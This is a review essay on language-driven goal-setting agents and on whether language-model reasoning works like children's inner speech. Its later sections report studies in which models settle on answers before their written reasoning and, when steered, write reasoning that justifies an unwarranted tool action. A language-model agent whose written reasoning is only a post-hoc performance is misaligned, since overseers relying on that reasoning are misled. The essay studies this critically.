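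The average also depends heavily on one kind of goal, since 48 of the 64 goals the partner never mentioned involve growing plants or "living things". Agents without imagination already did well on most of the simpler combinations, such as grasping a red tree after learning about red things and trees separately. So the improvement from 0.51 to 0.76 probably reflects success at growing plants more than a general ability to handle new sentences.

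The plant goals show how imagination helps. Before the agents began to imagine goals, Colas and colleagues tested them by asking them to grow plants. The agents brought food and water equally often, as they would for an animal, although only water makes plants grow. Once they started setting themselves these goals, they gradually brought more water. Their reward function had learned from animals what growing looks like, and from sentences about grasping which objects were plants, so it could recognise a plant that had grown and give a reward only when the agent had brought water. The new sentence gave the agent only the goal, so it had to find out by trial and error how to achieve it.

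Agents that imagine goals by swapping words can use only words they have heard. The partner never used "flower", so the agents could not imagine a goal that contained it, and they did badly when Colas and colleagues gave them one.

The quality of the imagined goals mattered too. Random strings of familiar words did not reliably improve success on the unmentioned goals, so the benefit did not come simply from practising with more sentences. When a larger share of the imagined goals was impossible, the benefit was also too small to distinguish from chance. But in this small world, agents that imagined goals by swapping words did about as well as agents given a perfect list of the missing goals, even though more than half of the goals they imagined were useless.

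Colas and colleagues also tested how much the agents needed their partner. They compared agents with imagination, whose partner was present in only about 10 per cent of episodes, with agents without imagination, whose partner was always present. When the partner's episodes were scattered throughout training, the two groups did about equally well on the unmentioned goals. When the partner was present for the first 10 per cent of episodes and then never returned, the agents with imagination did better. The early descriptions presumably gave them a reward function that worked for the rest of their training. Colas and colleagues liken this to children needing less attention as they grow up.

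In another test, the partner gave only one true and one false description per episode, or did so in only half of the episodes. Agents with imagination still did as well as agents that lacked imagination but heard every true description. IMAGINE can therefore learn from a partner that gives fewer descriptions, although these comparisons used only five training runs each and the partner never made a mistake.

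### DECSTR learns skills before words

IMAGINE has no meaningful goals until its partner speaks, whereas infants reach for things and bang them together long before they understand sentences. *Grounding Language to Autonomously-Acquired Skills via Goal Generation* (Akakzia, Colas and colleagues, 2020) introduces DECSTR, an agent that starts without language. DECSTR uses a simulated robot arm to move three blocks. It first learns to arrange the blocks, then learns what sentences about them mean, and finally follows instructions.

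In the first stage, the agent's goals are arrangements of the blocks, which it represents as answers to nine yes-or-no questions. Three are about whether two blocks are close together, one for each pair, and six are about whether one particular block is above another. Only 35 of the 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers are physically possible. Akakzia and colleagues chose "close" and "above" because research by the psychologist Jean Mandler suggests that infants understand these relations very early. They built both into the agent and describe them as innate.

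DECSTR can aim only for arrangements that it has already produced. It sorts them into five groups according to when it discovered them, regularly tests itself on each group and compares its newer results with its older ones. It then chooses a group with a probability proportional to

(1 − recent success rate) × (size of the change in success rate).

The following example uses invented figures for four groups.

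| Group | Older success | Recent success | Score | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks far apart | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 × 0 = 0 | 0 |
| Blocks close together | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 33% |
| Stacks of two | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 67% |
| Stacks of three | 0 | 0 | 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 |

As with the simpler measure of learning progress, the agent ignores what it has mastered and what it cannot yet do at all. But it also returns to putting blocks close together, because the formula counts a decline as a reason to practise, an approach Chartouny and colleagues later recommended.

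In this stage, a social partner helps DECSTR without speaking. After the agent has explored alone for a while, the partner begins 21 per cent of rounds with two blocks already stacked and 9 per cent with three. It also puts a block in the agent's gripper in half of all rounds. Akakzia and colleagues again cite Vygotsky's zone of proximal development. Agents did worse without this help. The full version of DECSTR learned to produce all 35 arrangements.

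In the second stage, DECSTR keeps pursuing its own goals, and the partner describes one change that each attempt caused, using one of 102 sentences such as "get red above green". From 5,000 examples, the agent learns to generate new arrangements that would make a given sentence true, starting from the current arrangement. For example, a pyramid and several kinds of stack would all put the red block close to the green one.

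In the final stage, the partner gave instructions. DECSTR succeeded on its first attempt 89 per cent of the time and within five attempts 99 per cent. If one arrangement proved too difficult, DECSTR could try another that fitted the same sentence. It could also handle instructions combined with "and", "or" and "not" by working out which arrangements satisfied each part and comparing the lists.

Akakzia and colleagues compared DECSTR with an agent more like IMAGINE. This agent used sentences directly as goals from the start, and had a perfect reward function but no goal imagination. It succeeded 76 per cent of the time, and extra attempts did not help because it never learned to stack.

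Another comparison suggests that learning skills before words does not fully explain why DECSTR did better. Akakzia and colleagues built a third agent that also learned skills first but used exact block positions as its goals. It mastered the arrangements faster than DECSTR but was bad at learning which positions fitted a sentence, and none of the goals it generated for new sentences were correct. DECSTR had an easier job because its built-in questions about "close" and "above" nearly matched the sentences it was later given.

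DECSTR's early exploration follows Piaget's view that children act on the world before they can talk about it, and the idea of a partner's help comes from Vygotsky. In the first stage, DECSTR discovers goals without language. It later connects sentences to arrangements it can already represent, which is close to the communicative view that goals come first and words convey them.

### The teachability checklist

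Neither agent learns from people in most of the ways children do. Sigaud and colleagues reviewed research on parents, tutors and children to work out what was missing. They distinguish direct instruction, in which an adult sets each goal, from free play and guided play. In guided play, the child explores for herself and an adult steps in to make her discoveries more useful. Research on education suggests that guided play works best, but Sigaud and colleagues found no real counterpart to it in AI.

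One of their main sources is a study by David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross, in which a tutor helped 30 children build a pyramid from blocks. The children first played freely with the blocks. The tutor then had to interest them in the pyramid, keep them working on it and stop them from giving up in frustration. The children imitated only what they could already do fairly well, and none blindly copied the tutor's movements. They used the demonstrations to see what to do next.

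Sigaud and colleagues drew on this and other research to list 19 properties. Some belong to the learner, such as setting goals, learning by watching and recognising when someone is trying to teach. Others belong to the tutor, who should keep the learner motivated and track what the learner can do. The rest concern how the two communicate through words and actions.

They used the list to assess IMAGINE, DECSTR and GANGSTR, a successor to DECSTR. GANGSTR works with five blocks and can break a goal into steps, but it uses no language. Its tutor, another program, keeps a copy of the agent's map of discovered arrangements. The tutor first suggests a goal at the edge of the map. If the agent reaches it, the tutor suggests a new arrangement just one block move beyond it. The agent remembers both goals and can practise them alone.

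GANGSTR learned best when the tutor suggested a moderate share of its goals, rather than all or none. Sigaud and colleagues see a parallel with guided play. The tutor also comes closer to working within the learner's zone of proximal development than the partners in IMAGINE and DECSTR do, because it adjusts its suggestions to what the learner can already do. Some of Sigaud and colleagues' ratings appear below.

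| Property | IMAGINE | DECSTR | GANGSTR with its tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sets its own goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Breaks goals into steps | No | No | Yes |
| Learns language proficiently | Partly | Partly | No |
| Learns by watching others | No | No | No |
| Recognises when someone is teaching | No | No | No |
| Internalises social guidance | No | No | Yes |
| Tutor works in the zone of proximal development | Partly | Partly | Yes |

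Surprisingly, GANGSTR gets a yes for internalisation even though it is the only one of the three without language, because it keeps practising goals that came from its tutor. IMAGINE gets a no, although the 2022 proposal, which shares two authors with the checklist, presents it as an agent that has internalised the production of language. The ratings seem to be about internalising guidance, whereas the proposal is about internalising speech. An agent could take over a tutor's goals without any words, or learn to produce a partner's sentences without accepting advice.

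When GANGSTR's tutor suggests a goal, the agent pursues it immediately, even though it has goals of its own. Sigaud and colleagues think a more realistic agent would have to weigh the tutor's goal against its own. They expect that some agents would then be easier to teach than others, as some children are.

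## Is a language model's text like inner speech?

IMAGINE and DECSTR had to learn what sentences mean from a program that described their actions to them. Since 2023, researchers have often skipped this stage by giving the agent a pretrained language model, which can already describe events, suggest goals and judge whether they have been achieved. Such an agent is fluent from the start, but whether it has anything like inner speech depends on how it uses the language and on how much it matters where the language came from.

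### LMA3 gets its goals from ChatGPT

*Augmenting Autotelic Agents with Large Language Models* (Colas, Teodorescu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LMA3, an agent that acts in a text-based kitchen. The kitchen has seven pieces of furniture, four tools and seven ingredients, and is the same in every episode. At each of 25 steps, the agent reads a description of its situation and picks a command, such as opening the fridge. Nobody gives it a list of goals or a reward. Instead, ChatGPT does three jobs for it.

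ChatGPT's first job is to describe each episode after it ends, by reading the record of what the agent did and listing up to ten goals that the agent achieved. If the agent happened to put a knife in a drawer, the list might include "tidy up the kitchen by putting the knife in the cutlery drawer". For each goal, the agent stores the shortest sequence of actions it has found.

ChatGPT's second job is to read the record again and judge whether the agent achieved the goals it was pursuing and those on the new list. These judgements serve as the goal-achievement reward function.

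ChatGPT's third job, which begins after 4,000 episodes, is to propose goals. It receives the previous episode and up to 60 goals that the agent has already reached, and combines two to four of them into a harder goal. For example, it might propose making a meal of roasted potato and fried apple by frying the apple, slicing the potato and putting the potato in the oven. The agent replays its stored actions for each step, sometimes cutting the last step short, and then tries random actions, favouring those it has rarely used.

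In 10,000 episodes, LMA3 collected about 9,000 differently worded goals. Some mean the same thing, since "grab" and "pick up" count as different. Others, such as "waste food" and "find out whether the keyholder has something on it", are well beyond what IMAGINE could produce by swapping words.

Colas and colleagues also wrote 69 goals, such as slicing a yellow potato, and report that LMA3 could achieve 98 per cent of them. They got this figure by searching the agent's stored actions with a program that recognised exactly those goals. The agent had done nearly all of these things at some point, but ChatGPT's descriptions had not always mentioned them. A version in which ChatGPT never proposed goals also scored 98 per cent, so the score on this test depended mostly on the descriptions.

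The proposals added only a little variety, and nearly all of them were recipes, which Colas and colleagues attributed to the limited kitchen setting. Variety increased more when the researchers gave ChatGPT eleven imaginative examples of how to describe an episode. It fell sharply when ChatGPT wasn't asked to reason in writing before replying. ChatGPT also misjudged some episodes. When people checked 100 of them, they found that it had accepted 9 per cent of the failures as successes and rejected 9 per cent of the successes.

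Colas and colleagues call the language model "an imperfect model of human cultural transmission", which fits better than "inner speech". In LMA3, ChatGPT describes, suggests and judges, as a parent might. *Developmental Scaffolding with Large Language Models*, by Celik, Ahmetoglu and colleagues, explicitly gives a language model the parent's role of guiding a robot's early exploration. LMA3 never takes over any of ChatGPT's jobs. IMAGINE could carry on after its partner left because it had learned to judge its own success, but without ChatGPT, LMA3 would have only stored actions.

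### When the model also acts

Later agents rely on the language model in different ways. In *Autotelic LLM-based exploration for goal-conditioned RL*, the model writes each goal as a short program that calculates the reward, so the model doesn't have to judge every attempt. A separate learner chooses among these goals based on learning progress.

In many agents from 2025 and 2026, the language model chooses the actions itself, without a separate learner. *LLM Agents Beyond Utility* points out that such an agent's standing instructions still limit which tasks it sets itself, even when they are as vague as "maximize your long-term creative impact in the environment". *Look Before You Leap* (2026) defines exploration as a process separate from working on a task.

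These agents look more like a person talking herself through a job than LMA3 does. The same model writes a goal, reasons about it and issues the next command, and everything it has written becomes part of its input for the next word.

### The case for the likeness

In *The Talking of the Bot with Itself*, the philosopher Buckner argues that people expect the wrong thing of a language model when they ask whether it is intelligent on its own. He says that a pure language model knows "both too much and too little" to resemble a person. It has learned from millions of people who disagree with one another, but it lacks lasting memories, steady goals, senses and an imagination. A chatbot may reply angrily to an insult, but if you delete the insult from the conversation, no trace of the anger remains. Buckner accepts that this describes early models such as GPT-3 better than later ones, to which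 companies have added some of the missing parts.

Buckner suggests making the language model one component of a larger system, where it could serve some of the functions of inner speech in people. A child learning to tie her shoes has to remember the order of the steps, watch the right part of the lace and keep the aim in mind. A rhyme about rabbit ears helps her with all of this, though she still uses her eyes and hands to tie the laces. A language model might similarly supply names and the order of steps to other components that handle vision, memory and planning. This is compatible with the evidence from Fedorenko and colleagues that people reason largely outside the brain's language areas, because Buckner's proposal requires language only to coordinate the other components.

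Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026), in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides*, built a component of roughly this kind for agents that learn by imitating people. Ordinary imitation learning trains a policy to copy what a person did in each situation. But two people in the same situation may act differently, and Trivedi and colleagues think this is partly because they are saying different things to themselves. Their system, MIMIC, therefore first turns the recent scene into a code that stands for inner speech. The policy then chooses an action from the scene and the code together.

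Nobody recorded the demonstrators' thoughts, so a language model that can interpret images generated them. Given short clips of the demonstrations, eight at a time, it generated thoughts that might distinguish each clip from the others. A smaller network then learned to produce codes for such thoughts from the last few images alone.

Trivedi and colleagues say the design reflects three properties Vygotsky attributed to inner speech. Inner speech concerns actions and relations more than objects, so it is more like "moving left to coordinate" than "the box is on the left". It packs a lot of meaning into a small space, which they imitate by compressing the codes. It also regulates behaviour over time, so MIMIC keeps each code for several steps before replacing it.

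On a task in which a robot lines up a box, MIMIC succeeded 80 per cent of the time with the settings that gave the most successes, compared with 66 per cent for the same kind of policy without inner speech. Those settings made the robot's behaviour slightly less varied. Settings chosen for variety gave a 72 per cent success rate. In the cooking game Overcooked, where the agent worked with a program standing in for a human partner, the average reward rose from 115.8 to 151.8 in one kitchen and from 215.8 to 227.6 in another.

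The link to Vygotsky's theory is looser than the gains might suggest. When Trivedi and colleagues replaced the inner speech with random numbers on the box task, the robot did worse than with language but better than with neither, so some of the benefit may come from any extra signal that varies. They rely on a standard mechanism for the first of Vygotsky's properties, and the policy without inner speech has that mechanism too. They do not claim that MIMIC works as a brain does. The feature closest to Vygotsky's theory may be one they added for convenience. A designer can replace the first code with a written instruction, such as to grip the box from the right, so other people's words and the agent's own guide the policy in the same way.

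Hsing's *MIRROR* (2025) gives chatbots an inner monologue for a different purpose, to help them remember what matters to the user. Between replies, one component writes notes on goals, reasoning and memory, and another condenses them into a short first-person account that it rewrites every turn. In one example, a user mentions a trauma involving avalanches, changes the subject, and later asks about backcountry skiing. Across seven language models, the average success rate in such conversations rose from 69 to 84 per cent. Hsing cites Vygotsky, but the main comparisons add or remove whole components, so they do not show whether a first-person monologue works better than a plain memo with the same facts.

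### A speaker without a childhood

These comparisons concern what the words are used for. Vygotsky's theory also explains how a child comes to use them, and language models are only weakly similar in this respect. He argued that children first speak to other people and later direct that speech at themselves. A language model learns from text that adults mostly wrote for others to read. It never takes part in those exchanges, and it doesn't go through a later stage of directing its own requests for help to itself. When companies train a model to reason in writing, they typically reward reasoning that ends in a correct answer, which also differs from the development Vygotsky described.

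Vygotsky's claim is about one learner who uses the same words first with others and then alone. A language model's training text is arguably social, since people wrote it for each other, but that doesn't make the model such a learner. MIMIC doesn't fit the claim either, because its small network learns to imitate captions that another model wrote about strangers.

Even without that history, a model might talk to itself as children do. Liang, Tay and Dennis (2026), in *Private speech*, tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had not been specially trained to reason in writing. They told it that it was a three- or four-year-old alone in a room with blocks on the floor, and let it continue for 20 short responses. In eight such sessions, it produced 509 utterances, such as "Ooo, blocky!". The researchers removed its descriptions of what the imaginary child was doing and sorted the utterances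 into ten categories that psychologists use for children, including plans, exclamations and commands to oneself.

They then correlated this mix with the mixes from two studies of children.

| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o and 18 Turkish children in free play | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o and 32 children in an earlier study, building with a set goal | 0.01 |
| The two groups of children | 0.13 |

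Liang and colleagues think the task explains this pattern. GPT-4o and the Turkish children could use the blocks however they liked, while the other children had a model to copy and an adult to help them. That is plausible, but the two studies also differed in country, language and decade, and both were small. If children's profiles can differ this much, GPT-4o's match with one of them is weak evidence of a general likeness.

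The 0.93 correlation also rests on only ten numbers, one of which is very large. Descriptions of the task or surroundings made up 49 per cent of GPT-4o's utterances and were unusually common among the Turkish children too. If two speakers each devoted half of their remarks to descriptions and divided the rest in unrelated ways, the correlation could still be about 0.9. None of GPT-4o's utterances fell outside the nine named categories, whereas a fifth of the children's remarks in the earlier study did. Liang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's training keeps it on the topic of the prompt.

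A more basic problem is that the model was role-playing. A model trained on many stories about children can write another one when asked to be a child alone with blocks. There were no blocks, so the words guided no actions, and even a perfect match would have shown only that GPT-4o can imitate how children talk. Liang and colleagues acknowledge this problem and also ran a second test without role-play, in which they asked an older model to recall lists of 100 to 300 items. The model sometimes added phrases such as "as best you can", which it did not do with lists of seven items. The researchers compare this with children talking to themselves when a task is hard, but it could equally be the model's output breaking down on long lists.

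### Does written reasoning produce the answer?

Piaget thought that a child's self-talk merely accompanied her activity, while Vygotsky thought that it could direct what she did. Researchers can ask the same question about the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers, and they have better tools for answering it. They can easily change one sentence of the model's reasoning and rerun the model from that point, whereas a psychologist can stop a child from talking but can't change one sentence of her self-talk and replay what follows.

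In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence of a model's reasoning affected its final answer to ten difficult mathematics problems. For each sentence, they had the model continue 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, then compared the final answers. From the second set, they counted only continuations in which the model wrote something different at that point. Sentences that made a plan or reconsidered an earlier step changed the answers most. Calculations changed them less, perhaps because an earlier plan had already made those calculations likely. Vygotsky gave planning aloud a similar role. But Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solved only a quarter to three quarters of the time, where reasoning could most affect the answer.

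*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (Jia and Mu, 2026) compared reasoning on easier and harder questions. Jia and Mu took reasoning that had led to a correct answer, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and let the model continue. If the model still reached the right answer, the altered step had not determined it. The results below are for Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small model from Google.

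| Type of question | Usual accuracy | Wrong answer after a planted error |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu had changed numbers in the mathematics questions but used false statements in the others, so they also tried each kind of error on both easy and hard problems. Difficulty mattered far more than the kind of error. False statements misled the model on only 6.5 per cent of the school mathematics questions, while changed numbers misled it 64.5 per cent of the time on harder arithmetic.

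Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning goes from decorative to necessary as tasks get harder for the model. Vygotsky made a similar claim about difficulty, but he was describing how much children talk, not how much the talk affects them. Another possible explanation is that a model is worse at spotting mistakes in questions that are hard for it, so it might follow the planted error even if it relies on its own steps no more than usual.

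*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found another problem with experiments that plant errors. Many show the model complete reasoning that ends with a line such as "The answer is 24". When Garcia left the reasoning correct but made the last line wrong, small models usually gave the wrong answer, while a larger one did so only about 1 per cent of the time. Such tests may therefore measure whether a model copies the last answer it sees. Jia and Mu avoid much of this problem by cutting the reasoning short, though some of their planted errors state a wrong answer outright.

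In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) changed the activity inside a language model without changing the words it had written. They gave Qwen3-4B, a small model, puzzles that required it to follow a chain of two to six facts about invented names and write down each name as it went. At the point where the model wrote a name, they replaced its internal activity with activity from a run in which that step had led to a different name. If the model used the step, its answer should change to a specific other name that they could work out in advance. This happened 77 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent when they made the replacement at a random place. Editing the written name changed the answer 88 per cent of the time, so tests that only edit text may somewhat exaggerate how much the steps matter.

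Models don't always depend more on their written steps when a task is harder. Here, the steps of Qwen3-4B mattered about equally in short and long chains, while those of a weaker model, Qwen3-1.7B, mattered less as the chains got longer, falling from 68 to 30 per cent.

### Reasoning after the decision

A model may also settle on an answer but keep writing as if it were still working it out. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, trained a program to predict the final answers of two large models from their internal activity while they were still writing. On questions that mainly required recall, the program could often predict the answer almost from the beginning, long before the text revealed it. On graduate-level science questions, its predictions improved gradually as the reasoning progressed. Stopping the models once the program could predict the answer with high confidence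 cut the text by up to 80 per cent on the easier questions and 30 per cent on the harder ones, with similar accuracy.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, likewise found that models often settle on an answer in a single step and that further reasoning doesn't change it. Garcia, by contrast, found that models fixed their answers early in under 5 per cent of cases, but most of the cases tested were mathematics problems, in which a model may have no answer until it has done the calculations.

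A self-chosen goal is more a decision than a calculation, so experiments on decisions may be more relevant. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to use a tool, such as a search engine. They could predict the decision with high accuracy before the model wrote any reasoning. When they pushed the model's internal activity towards the opposite decision, its behaviour changed in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test.

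The written reasoning often justified the change. In one example, a user asked for a song when the model's only tool set the volume. Normally the model explained that it couldn't play music. When the researchers pushed it towards using a tool, it reasoned in writing that it should set the volume to 100, and did so.

This resembles a child who announces a plan she has already made, but the reasoning may still have had an effect. The early prediction agreed with the one at the end of the reasoning a little over 80 per cent of the time, so some decisions may have changed along the way. Qwen3-4B was also easier to push when it reasoned in writing than when it answered directly. The text may have helped the push affect the action, but the researchers kept pushing while the model wrote, so longer reasoning also gave them more time to push.

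*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) examined another kind of decision, whether to comply with a request or refuse it. In all four models it tested, the first fifth of the reasoning usually determined the outcome, and most of the later sentences made no difference. The paper notes that some requests are so clear-cut that deciding early is not a flaw.

The closest test involving self-chosen goals is in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*. In a game, 175 people and five language models repeatedly chose which of six potions to make and tried to work out its recipe. People tended to learn several recipes and then practise them in turn. GPT-5 and Qwen3 32B more often returned to a potion they had already solved. As a result, they succeeded more often than people during the game but did worse in a surprise test on all six potions.

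When the researchers had three of the models reason in writing before each choice, all three succeeded more often, but GPT-5 chose much the same goals as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been the most like people, repeated itself less and rotated through the potions more. The researchers suggest that reasoning helped it find the recipes sooner, leaving more time to practise them in turn. If so, the reasoning changed its goals mainly by making it better at the game. The game offered only six goals, so reasoning could not have given it a new one.

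## Which developmental claims the agents test

What we can learn about children from an agent depends on how its designers use psychology. The designers of IMAGINE took ideas from research on children but collected no data from children.

Some designers only borrow an idea from developmental psychology. They need no evidence about children, because an idea can improve a robot even if it is wrong about people, but they should describe the idea fairly and say what the agent leaves out. Colas and colleagues slightly overstate Vygotsky's findings. They write that he realised children were using language to generate new plans and goals, but his evidence for new goals was a few observations, such as the boy with the broken pencil.

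An agent can also show that a mechanism can produce a result, if the designers didn't build the result in by hand and it weakens when they remove the mechanism. If the mechanism is meant to explain children's development, the agent shouldn't need anything children lack, such as millions of practice attempts.

The most demanding use of these agents is to predict what children will do. Researchers should state the prediction before they see the data, measure children and agents in the same way, and check that rival views predict something else. A match to known results is weaker evidence if researchers adjusted the model to produce it, because a flexible model can match many patterns.

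### A reviewer's objection

When Colas and colleagues submitted the IMAGINE paper in 2020, one reviewer asked whether the works they cited showed that language changes how children explore. The reviewer wondered how anyone could separate the effect of language from that of "mental maturity", because children mature in many other ways while learning to talk. A child who narrates her play would count as evidence only if she also played differently.

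The published paper still makes the claim, citing Piaget's and Vygotsky's accounts of self-talk. Neither man compared how similar children explore with and without language. Psychologists can't randomly assign toddlers to learn to talk late, and late talkers often differ from other children in other ways.

The best reply is that researchers can run this experiment on agents. Colas and colleagues switched on goal imagination after 6,000 episodes in some agents, after 48,000 in others and never in the rest. The agents were otherwise alike, so maturity cannot explain the differences between them. They also counted how often the agents did things that would look deliberate to a person, whether or not the agent was aiming for them. Agents that imagined goals did more of the things their partner had never described, which is the kind of change the reviewer wanted to see in children.

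Blindly swapping words helped the agents learn even though so many of the resulting goals were impossible. That wasn't obvious in advance, and it is useful to know even if children form goals in some other way. Imagination helped only agents that processed each object separately. Psychologists could test whether something similar is true of children. If so, a child who cannot yet apply what she knows about one object to another should gain little from making up sentences.

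But DECSTR set its own goals before it learned any language, so at least two quite different mechanisms can produce self-chosen goals. Children might use either or both.

### Six claims

| Claim about children | What designers built in | What they varied | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other people's descriptions can supply goals | A partner that is never wrong, and a rule that stores its descriptions as goals | How often the partner speaks and how much it describes | Whether children adopt such descriptions as goals, and how mistakes affect them |
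| Recombining words yields useful new goals | The swapping rule, a simple grammar and a scene already divided into objects | Whether and when agents imagine goals, and how many of the goals are possible | Whether children do this, and whether it works with richer language |
| Help can be withdrawn | A reward function that learns from descriptions | Whether descriptions continue throughout training or stop early | Descriptions that fade because the learner has improved |
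| Self-talk rises with difficulty | One goal sentence per episode, however hard the goal | Nothing relevant | Whether an agent free to stay silent would talk more on hard tasks |
| Speech shortens as it turns inward | A fixed grammar in IMAGINE, compressed codes in MIMIC | Nothing relevant | Whether speech would shorten without a designer compressing it |
| Language is necessary for choosing goals | The ideas of "close" and "above" in DECSTR | Whether goals are sentences or arrangements of blocks | Which goals, if any, children cannot form without language |

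The agents provide the most support for the first three claims, but they show only that the proposed mechanisms can work. Unlike IMAGINE, a child who hears "you've spilled the milk" may not want to spill it again. In the experiments on withdrawing help, the researchers decided in advance when the partner would speak, whereas a parent tends to say less as the child gets better.

IMAGINE cannot test whether self-talk increases as tasks get harder. Testing this would require an agent that can act with or without talking, and for which talking has a drawback, such as taking time. The same agent could test whether speech gets shorter. If using fewer words took less time, the agent might learn to leave out what it already knew, as Vygotsky thought people do.

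DECSTR can choose simple goals, such as stacking blocks, without language, so not every learner needs language to choose goals of this kind. This does not settle whether a child needs words to think of building a bridge.

Language models have made agents' goals much more like those of children at play, but they don't help with this question. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, left thirteen agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on separate simulated islands for thirty hours. Each island had hills, twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. The agents had no task, though a file described them as curious and easily bored. One laid out the cubes as a clock face and, at four o'clock, stood in position as the hour hand. It later cancelled its own juggling record because it decided the catches had not been genuine. Another lost the ring in the sea and built a heart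 to commemorate it.

Cloos and colleagues compared this behaviour with theories of play and examples of human play, but had no children play on the island. They also tested whether the agents' written notes mattered. After thirty hours, agents could put an average of 10.3 objects on the island's highest point in an hour, compared with 3.5 for newcomers. When the researchers deleted from one agent's notes every mention of a trick for making extra cubes, the number of towers it built fell from six to two on average. But the notes had to matter, because these agents could keep what they had learned only in their files, whereas children can also remember things without putting them into words.

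### Fitting a model of inner speech to people

Other researchers have built models to match human data. Granato, Borghi and Baldassarre (2020) modelled the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test in *A computational model of language functions in flexible goal-directed behaviour*. In this test, a person sorts cards by colour, shape or number without being told which rule is correct. The experimenter says only whether each choice is right, and changes the rule without warning after a run of correct answers.

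For each rule, the model stores a number representing its tendency to use that rule. After each card, feedback raises or lowers the number for the rule the model just used. An inner-speech component receives the same rule and feedback and changes the number further. The researchers could adjust four settings: sensitivity to errors, speed of forgetting, distractibility, and the weight of inner speech, which runs from 0 to 1. They chose the values that best reproduced students' scores in a published experiment.

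| What the students did | Weight of inner speech | Errors made by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Sorted cards only | 0.81 | 12.4 |
| Sorted while tapping a finger to a rhythm | 0.23 | 18.3 |
| Sorted while repeating "na" to a rhythm | 0.14 | 22.9 |

The weight was lowest when the students' mouths were busy, as expected if inner speech helps with the task. But tapping lowered it almost as much, even though tapping shouldn't interfere much with inner speech. Granato and colleagues suggest that listening to the rhythm caused this drop. Researchers could check this by having people tap in time with a silent flashing light.

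The other settings also changed between the first and last rows. Sensitivity to errors fell from 0.49 to 0.14 and the speed of forgetting from 0.97 to 0.14, so the fit does not isolate the effect of language. A version of the model with no inner speech could also match the students who only sorted cards.

Removing inner speech from the model that relied on it raised its card-sorting errors from about 12 to 61. If people are like this model, those who lose their language as adults should become much worse at switching rules. Some people with severe aphasia can still plan and reason, which seems to count against this, although card sorting is a different task.

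In *A computational model of inner speech supporting flexible goal-directed behaviour in Autism*, Granato, Borghi and colleagues (2022) fitted the model to published card-sorting scores from several age groups. Among people without autism, the fitted weight of inner speech was 0.17 for children, 0.23 for teenagers, 0.33 for young adults and 0.52 for a slightly older group. For autistic people it was close to zero at every age. The weights are inferred from the scores, and no one in these groups had to sort cards with their speech blocked, so the increase is only indirect evidence that people without autism rely more on inner speech as they grow up.

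The results of the two studies are also hard to reconcile. The students in the first study had an average age of 20 and a weight of 0.81 without interference, well above the weight of any group in the second. The teenagers in the second study had no interference either, yet the model had exactly the same four settings for them as for the students who were tapping. The weight may therefore partly reflect other things that make people good at the test.

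### A robot that learns like a toddler?

In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration*, Tinker, Doya and Tani (2025) compared robots with children more loosely. They simulated a small vehicle with an arm and gave it commands made of a verb, a colour and an object, such as "watch magenta pillar". Ten robots trained on 60 of the 180 possible commands. When a robot did something it could have been told to do, a second voice named it, much as IMAGINE's partner would. The robots received a reward for obeying the command and, in some versions, a curiosity bonus for actions that led them to revise their expectations.

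Robots with the full curiosity bonus eventually succeeded on 85.1 per cent of attempts at commands they had not trained on, compared with 41 per cent for robots without it. Robots without the bonus reached 80.8 per cent when they trained for twice as long. Curiosity made learning faster but was not essential, as Tinker and colleagues acknowledge.

The size of the vocabulary seemed to matter more. Curious robots with only 48 possible commands succeeded on 29 per cent of the commands they hadn't been trained on. But the researchers always trained the robots on a third of the commands, so these robots had 16 examples instead of 60. We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the larger vocabulary or the extra examples helped.

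The closest parallel with children came when the researchers swapped the meanings of two commands. Nine of the ten robots at first did fairly well on these exceptions, then got worse and later recovered. Children learning English do something similar when they say "went", then "goed", then "went" again. The paper lists this pattern among its hypotheses, but Tinker calls it "a complete surprise" in *Curious robots mimic how children can learn to understand language*, an article from the researchers' institute, OIST. The researchers may not have predicted it. Much older neural networks without curiosity also produced the pattern, so it doesn't show that children learn as these robots do.

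The commands came from outside, so the study provides little evidence about self-chosen goals. Halfway through training, the robots often knocked objects over, which no command required. But the bonus rewarded novelty, so the robots may not have been pursuing any particular result. Tani himself says that "the robots are not thinking like children".

### Children and agents in the same world

Kosoy, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring Exploration*, note that researchers often take inspiration from human exploration without checking whether their agents explore as people do. They let children explore mazes in a video game with a controller that allowed the same four movements an agent would have. The children first explored freely and then looked for a gummy in a second maze with the same layout. Those who had seen the most of the first maze found the gummy in 66 steps on average,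 compared with 95 for those who had seen the least.

The researchers compared the children with a simple search program that follows each path to its end and then returns to the last path it left unexplored. The children's choices matched the program's 90 per cent of the time when they explored freely and 96 per cent when they looked for the gummy. An adult's instruction to find the gummy may have made them more systematic, but that task always came second, so practice could also explain the change. The results were early, and Kosoy and colleagues did not report testing any learning agents, though they expected most to behave differently from the children.

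Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, did test learning agents. They analysed how 26 children aged eight and over, 24 adults and several kinds of agent played Crafter, a game like Minecraft in which players collect materials and make tools. The people had up to 20 minutes and were not told what to achieve. Adults generally explored best, and agents needed over a hundred times as many actions as people to do about as well.

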